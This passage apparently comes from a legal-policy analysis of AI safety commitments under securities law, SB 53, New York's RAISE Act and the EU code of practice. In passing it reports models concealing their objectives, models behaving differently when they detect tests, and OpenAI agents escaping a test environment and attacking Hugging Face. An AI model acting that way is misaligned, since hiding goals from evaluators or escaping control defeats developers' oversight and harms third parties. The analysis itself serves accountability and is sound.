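- its safeguards "are incomplete" and people have already got around them, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026)
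- its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", because they have become better at concealing their objectives, and the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*
- its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, as Gadinis reports.

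These warnings protect Anthropic, because an investor who read that the safeguards were incomplete will struggle to claim that the company promised complete ones. The disclosure that people have already got around the safeguards also matters legally, because a company can mislead investors by describing a past event as a mere possibility. Facebook had warned investors that misuse of its users' data *could* harm its business, when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019, and in 2023 an appeals court let investors sue on the theory that the warning was misleading.

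Anthropic has also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes another warning, that any safety incident, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage the business. These warnings help future plaintiffs, because Anthropic could hardly argue after making them that a false statement about safety was immaterial. Gadinis adds that Anthropic's main customers are businesses such as banks and insurers, which pay for trust and predictability, so its investors are relying on its reputation for safety.

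Readers disagree about how candid the filing is. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since the filing is startling by Wall Street's standards but mild compared with what Anthropic's leaders have said. Chakravorti objects that the filing covers how AI could harm stockholders but not everyone else, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". Securities law would not require one, because its purpose is to inform investors.

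Gadinis notes that SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, described the chatbot Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes in its June 2026 prospectus as giving users "greater flexibility and control". SpaceX also warned that these modes increased the risk of non-consensual imagery and regulatory action. Securities law does not stop a company from selling a risky product if it describes the risk honestly to investors. Microsoft has warned investors since 2018 that problems with its AI could harm its reputation or make it liable.

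### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up. Zinner compares what the company told investors about this in three successive filings:

| Filing | What Anthropic wrote |
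|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It had already failed to notice one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The November 2 revision admitted a failure that had previously been described only as possible, a kind of correction Facebook failed to make. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November 10 determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news seems to have become public earlier through the prospectus than it would have under the safety policy alone, probably because the company faced Section 11 liability if it sold shares nine days later without mentioning it.

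Investors would have trouble proving the determination wrong. The independent evaluator METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private August risk report implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, just below the threshold. METR thought the company might have crossed it by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. The November determination depends on forecasts that Anthropic has not fully published. Under *Omnicare*, a plaintiff would need to show that the company did not believe its conclusion or hid facts that undercut it.

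It is also unclear whether the news was bad for investors. Mowshowitz considers AI that improves AI to be Anthropic's core business plan, and notes that the company says it will lose to its rivals without such AI. A statement warning the public of danger may therefore raise the share price. If the acceleration never came, investors might complain that Anthropic had exaggerated its progress.

Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Securities law required it to give an honest account but not to take any particular precaution. Anthropic voluntarily paused general releases later that month.

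### The sample promise in a prospectus

Suppose the sample company has a billion shares worth $100 each and repeats its promise to investors. It then secretly skips the outside test, says it took place, and earns its extra $300 million. Three months later, a newspaper exposes the lie and the share price falls to $94. Investors who bought 200 million shares in the meantime, and still hold them, have lost $1.2 billion. Investors who bought before the lie and kept their shares cannot recover anything.

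If the company risked having to pay the full $1.2 billion, and its loss of reputation cost $50 million, the breach would be unprofitable once the chance of paying exceeded about 21 percent. But securities class actions usually settle for less than a tenth of investors' estimated losses. With a settlement of $100 million, the company would still be $150 million ahead, even if it was certain to be caught. Insurance might cover part of the settlement. Current stockholders would bear the rest, while the executives who lied would often pay nothing.

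A company that breaks its promise openly is in a much better position. It expects a net gain of $250 million after the damage to its reputation, so its shares might rise by about 25 cents, and investors have no loss to recover. The public may be in more danger, but investors cannot sue on the public's behalf.

A company also loses nothing from a breach that stays secret, because its share price won't fall over something investors don't know about. The SEC can stop a company from misleading investors, but it cannot order the company to run the missing test.

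Investors' interest in safety depends on whether safety is profitable. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Some investors would want that authority to survive, because they fear a disaster or hold shares in many companies that a disaster could harm. Others would sue over revenue lost to a pause if they could.

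A company may also try to keep investors out of court with a clause that requires them to arbitrate disputes and bars class actions. In September 2025, the SEC said such a clause would no longer affect its decision to let an offering proceed. An amendment to Delaware's corporate law that year appears to forbid these clauses, but companies can incorporate elsewhere.

### Stockholder proposals

Investors can propose that a company make or keep a safety commitment and ask other stockholders to vote for the proposal. Under SEC Rule 14a-8, a listed company must generally include a qualifying stockholder's proposal in the materials it sends stockholders before its annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, but a large vote in favor can embarrass the board. In 2024, about 37 percent of the votes at Apple's meeting supported a request for a report on the company's use of AI and any ethical guidelines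 it had adopted.

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule and leave the subject to the states. A committee of Delaware lawyers published a possible replacement in November. The Corporation Law Council's *White Paper and Discussion Draft* (2026) would take effect only if the SEC went ahead and Delaware's legislature passed it. It is much stricter than the current rule:

| | SEC rule | Delaware draft |
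|---|---|---|
| Stock needed | $2,000 to $25,000, depending on how long the investor has held it | $250,000 alone, or $1 million with up to nine others |
| Number of advisory proposals | No overall limit | One to three a year at companies worth at least $30 billion, and none at smaller ones |
| Newly listed companies | No special delay | None for five years, unless the charter allows them sooner |

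If more proposals qualified than the draft allowed, those whose backers owned the most stock would go to a vote. A foundation with $1 million of shares could lose its place to a pension fund that owned more and had a proposal on an unrelated subject. The Corporation Law Council argues that clear limits are better than letting every company set its own, and that advisory votes let stockholders raise concerns without trying to replace directors.

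If the draft applied to Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, its stockholders could not propose an outside testing requirement until late 2031. After the five years, the company could ask its stockholders to opt out of advisory proposals altogether, though each class of voting stock would have to agree separately. If a testing proposal reached a vote, the founders' 50.1 percent would be enough to defeat it.

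## Statutes that enforce a company's own safety framework

Stockholders can only use a proposal to ask a company to keep a safety commitment, but a legislature can require it to. California and New York have passed laws that make large AI developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the truth about whether they are following it. The European Union gets a similar result from a voluntary code that supplements binding law.

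Under a framework statute, each company writes its own safety standard and the state penalises departures from it. In ordinary safety regulation, the state sets one standard for every company, as when an aviation authority decides how strong a wing must be. If two companies released equally dangerous models without an outside test, only the one that had promised a test would violate the framework statute.

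*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) described an earlier form of this idea, "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them or sends them back, and breaking them is then illegal. California's version does not require a regulator to approve the rules.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

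The law applies to a *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to a *large* frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Among them are:

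- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- its protection of unreleased model weights
- the risks of using its own models internally, including models that get around oversight

*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

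The company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. The words "comply with" turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty. But the framework only has to describe the company's approach to each subject, and the statute sets no minimum standard for that approach. A company could apparently satisfy the requirement on third parties by writing that it consults outside experts when it thinks they would help.

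Developers must also publish a *transparency report* for each new frontier model no later than its release. In it, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If none did, the company must disclose that, but it may still release the model.

### Changes, false statements and whistleblowers

A company can change its framework at any time without giving notice first. It must review the framework at least once a year, and within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version and a justification, but no official has to accept the justification.

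The statute does not settle which version of its framework a company must follow during the 30-day period before it has to publish a change. If a company weakens its framework privately on Monday, releases a model on Tuesday and publishes the new version three weeks later, a court might hold that the old version still applied on Tuesday, because the duty is to comply with a framework that the company has published.

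SB 53 also bans a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. Unlike the FTC, California does not have to show that the statement would matter to a customer. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but a company that fails to follow its framework cannot use this exemption to escape liability for that failure.

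Officials will often need employees' help to discover a breach. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a violation, or a substantial danger to the public, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. It does not protect reports to journalists. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

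SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law does not mention an injunction to stop a release.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

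The amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. The final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California generally allows companies 15 days to report them.

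New York's main addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Because it works on AI full time, it may notice a weak framework sooner than an attorney general who has many other responsibilities.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

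OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the code within weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act.

Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The code includes a requirement close to the sample promise. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they look for evaluators and find none. An EU signatory therefore has less freedom than a California developer to leave outside testing out of its framework.

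The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The Commission enforces the Act, not the code, but has said that for signatories it will focus on whether they follow the code.

| | California | New York | European Union |
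|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Who writes the rules | Each company | Each company, though a state office can add rules | The Act and the code, with details left to each company |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | State office and attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

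### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that this was the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this classification should also have triggered safeguards against *misalignment*, such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that its framework requires those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI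 disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

Whether this was a breach depends on two questions, the first of which is what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. If a judge did find them ambiguous, the court might read them against OpenAI, because courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. But courts are also reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear law, which could help OpenAI because SB 53 gives the framework some of the force of law.

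The second question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI complied with its framework if its own reading is right. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI broke the framework even if it sincerely believed otherwise, and its sincerity would mainly affect the size of the penalty. A late clarification would not help OpenAI much. If the clarification changed the framework's meaning, it was a modification that needed a published justification. Otherwise, the case would still depend on the original wording.

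The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 since then.

### Missing risk tiers

A second allegation leaves less room for interpretation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, its Frontier Governance Framework. In it, the company committed to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

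The Midas Project found that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had evaluated these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control. The company said that it was confident it complied with SB 53, and that a newer document explains how its existing practices match legal requirements.

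If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it probably failed to comply with its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it had a duty to summarise the results in its transparency reports. OpenAI could argue that its other evaluations were an adequate summary, but they left out loss of control, so the argument is hard to defend for that risk. On the published facts, this omission looks more likely to be a breach than the coding model's release, although it concerns paperwork, while the February allegation concerned missing safeguards.

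The case also shows that a company can keep two safety policies. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can put its ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and the promises it is least likely to break in the legally required one. The ban on misleading statements would still cover both, but the duty to comply might cover only the legally required policy.

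### Cases outside SB 53

SB 53 largely did not apply to OpenAI's most serious known incident, in which its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called its failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The gap is partly due to how the law defines a reportable incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm generally has to come from a catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

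California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which Marc Kasky had used against Nike. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

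The complaint's heading cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta had practical reasons to prefer those two laws, because both allow an injunction and the Unfair Competition Law's penalties can exceed SB 53's if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation.

California's Unfair Competition Law may also let private plaintiffs sue over violations of SB 53, because it bans "unlawful" business practices, including those that violate other statutes. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court let customers use it to sue over violations of a federal banking law that gave them no right to sue. SB 53 reserves its civil penalty for the attorney general, but it also preserves remedies under existing law. A private plaintiff could therefore argue that they can still seek an injunction, though not the penalty.

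In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups will have to show that they lost money or property. A 2023 California ruling helps them because it lets an organisation count as a loss the staff time it diverted to fighting the defendant's conduct.

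### Anthropic's August risk report

The most careful outside check on a developer's safety statements concerned Anthropic. In a public risk report in August 2026, the company wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in that version was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

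METR criticised the public wording in November. According to Brinsa, the 1.97-fold speed-up METR calculated from one indicator in the private report was just consistent with that wording, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

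To penalise Anthropic for the statement, the attorney general would have to establish roughly the following:

1. The statement was about catastrophic risk from frontier models, or about how Anthropic manages it. It probably was, because the company uses the threshold to decide when it needs stronger precautions.
2. It was materially misleading. A reader of "not yet" would not have guessed that Anthropic thought the opposite plausible, and a speed-up of 1.97 calls for much the same precautions as one of 2.
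3. It was not a reasonable statement made in good faith. This is where the case would probably fail. Anthropic's best estimate was below two, and the company itself gave METR the private report that led to the criticism.

So the sentence was probably not a breach, even though METR was right that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The outcome would be different if investigators found that Anthropic had chosen the wording to avoid triggering its own rules.

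Outsiders have trouble judging this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, but they must describe what they removed and keep the originals for five years. An attorney general could demand those originals, but Bonta's experience suggests that this may be slow, since his complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information and redacted messages.

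Evaluators also depend on the company's permission to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the same risk report in October. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage, though it did neither. A company that could suppress a bad result would satisfy the sample promise only in form, and SB 53 sets no rules for an evaluator's independence.

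### What a breach costs

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so it took in that amount about every 40 minutes.

In the running example, the company earns an extra $300 million by skipping its outside test and loses $50 million from damage to its reputation. Even if it is certain to pay the full $1 million fine, it comes out $249 million ahead. Fines would deter the breach only if a court counted at least 250 violations, and SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If each day of a three-month early release were a separate violation, the fines would come to about $90 million, far below the $250 million needed.

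A European fine could be much larger. At 3 percent of $13 billion in annual revenue, it would be $390 million, enough to make the breach unprofitable if the chance of paying it exceeded about 64 percent. With $50 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, and that threshold would fall to 17 percent. The Commission could also remove part of the gain by pulling the model from the market.

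California's SB 53 may influence directors more than the size of its fine suggests. Directors cannot lawfully choose to violate a statute because it is good business, though they are allowed to break a promise on the company's website for that reason. If the general counsel warns that a release would violate SB 53, the board therefore cannot justify approving it on business grounds, even if the penalty is trivial. Stockholders could sue directors who ignored the warning, but they would struggle to show that a breach worth $249 million to the company had harmed it.

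### The sample promise in a framework

How SB 53 affects the sample promise depends on where the company puts that promise. Suppose the company is a large frontier developer that wants to release a new frontier model.

| What the company does | Is it likely to breach SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Puts the promise in its framework, then skips the test | Yes |
| Skips the test and reports that it took place | Yes, twice: it broke the framework and made a false statement |
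| Puts the promise only in a voluntary policy, then openly skips the test | Probably not |
| Publishes a framework without the promise, justifies the change, then skips the test | No |
| Writes from the start that it uses outside evaluators "where appropriate" | No, unless it misstates what it did |

The fourth row shows the main weakness. The company can satisfy the statute by explaining that rivals have stopped testing and it cannot wait. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies are writing the standards others will grade them by, and that those standards are largely inadequate.

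Like consumer protection law, SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. But a large developer can't avoid making a framework public, and the framework must address all ten subjects. Journalists and rivals can then compare frameworks, and the embarrassment of publicly justifying the removal of a safety test might prevent some changes.

A legislature could make it harder for companies to weaken their safety frameworks without writing technical standards itself. It could require companies to give 90 days' notice before weakening a framework or, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, let a state office reject changes that lack a good reason. New York's office might be able to take steps like these through its rules, if the courts agree that the RAISE Act allows it. But a slow approval process would also delay corrections to tests that don't work.

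### Models below the compute threshold

A company can also fall outside these duties by training its models efficiently. California defines a frontier model by computing power because regulators can estimate it before anyone knows what a model can do. But as algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. If the computing power needed fell fivefold each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations one year would take 4 × 10²⁵ the next, and the law would no longer cover an equally dangerous model.

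Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer. But the requirements to have a framework and publish transparency reports, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, apply to its frontier models, so the company may have none of these duties for a model below the threshold. If its framework promises to cover smaller models, the state could argue that the company must keep that promise. The whistleblower provisions refer to general-purpose models of any size, so an employee of a frontier developer could still be protected when reporting a danger from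 a smaller model.

Counting rules narrow the gap somewhat, because the total includes the original training run a developer builds on as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether the computing power used to train a large model counts towards a smaller one trained on its outputs.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department can only advise, so legislators would have to pass a new law to change them. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ covers more models, and the Commission can also designate a model below it based on its capabilities. A capability test reflects the danger better, but companies may not know until late in training whether they are covered.

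### Federal preemption

Congress could override the state laws entirely, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law takes priority over a conflicting state law (*preemption*). By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The president cannot override state AI laws by executive order. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, instead told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and led to the FTC's proposed statement on steering AI outputs. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez et al., 2026) notes that Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

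Anyone suing to block SB 53 would have two main arguments. The first is that California is regulating business nationwide. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld a California ban on pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. The second is that making a company publish its views violates free speech. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. California could answer that a framework mostly contains facts about how a company tests a product, not opinions on political controversies.

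Supporters of preemption want one national standard instead of separate state rules. A national standard is less urgent because the New York and California laws are similar, though more states may pass their own. Newsom defended California's role by pointing to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Congress has so far been reluctant to override state laws without replacing them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

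By mid-November 2026, a comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress but had not passed, according to Barmann. Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill. The draft would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

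Under that draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. If a company skipped a promised test, that alone would not meet the standard, since the test might be the only way to find out whether the danger existed.
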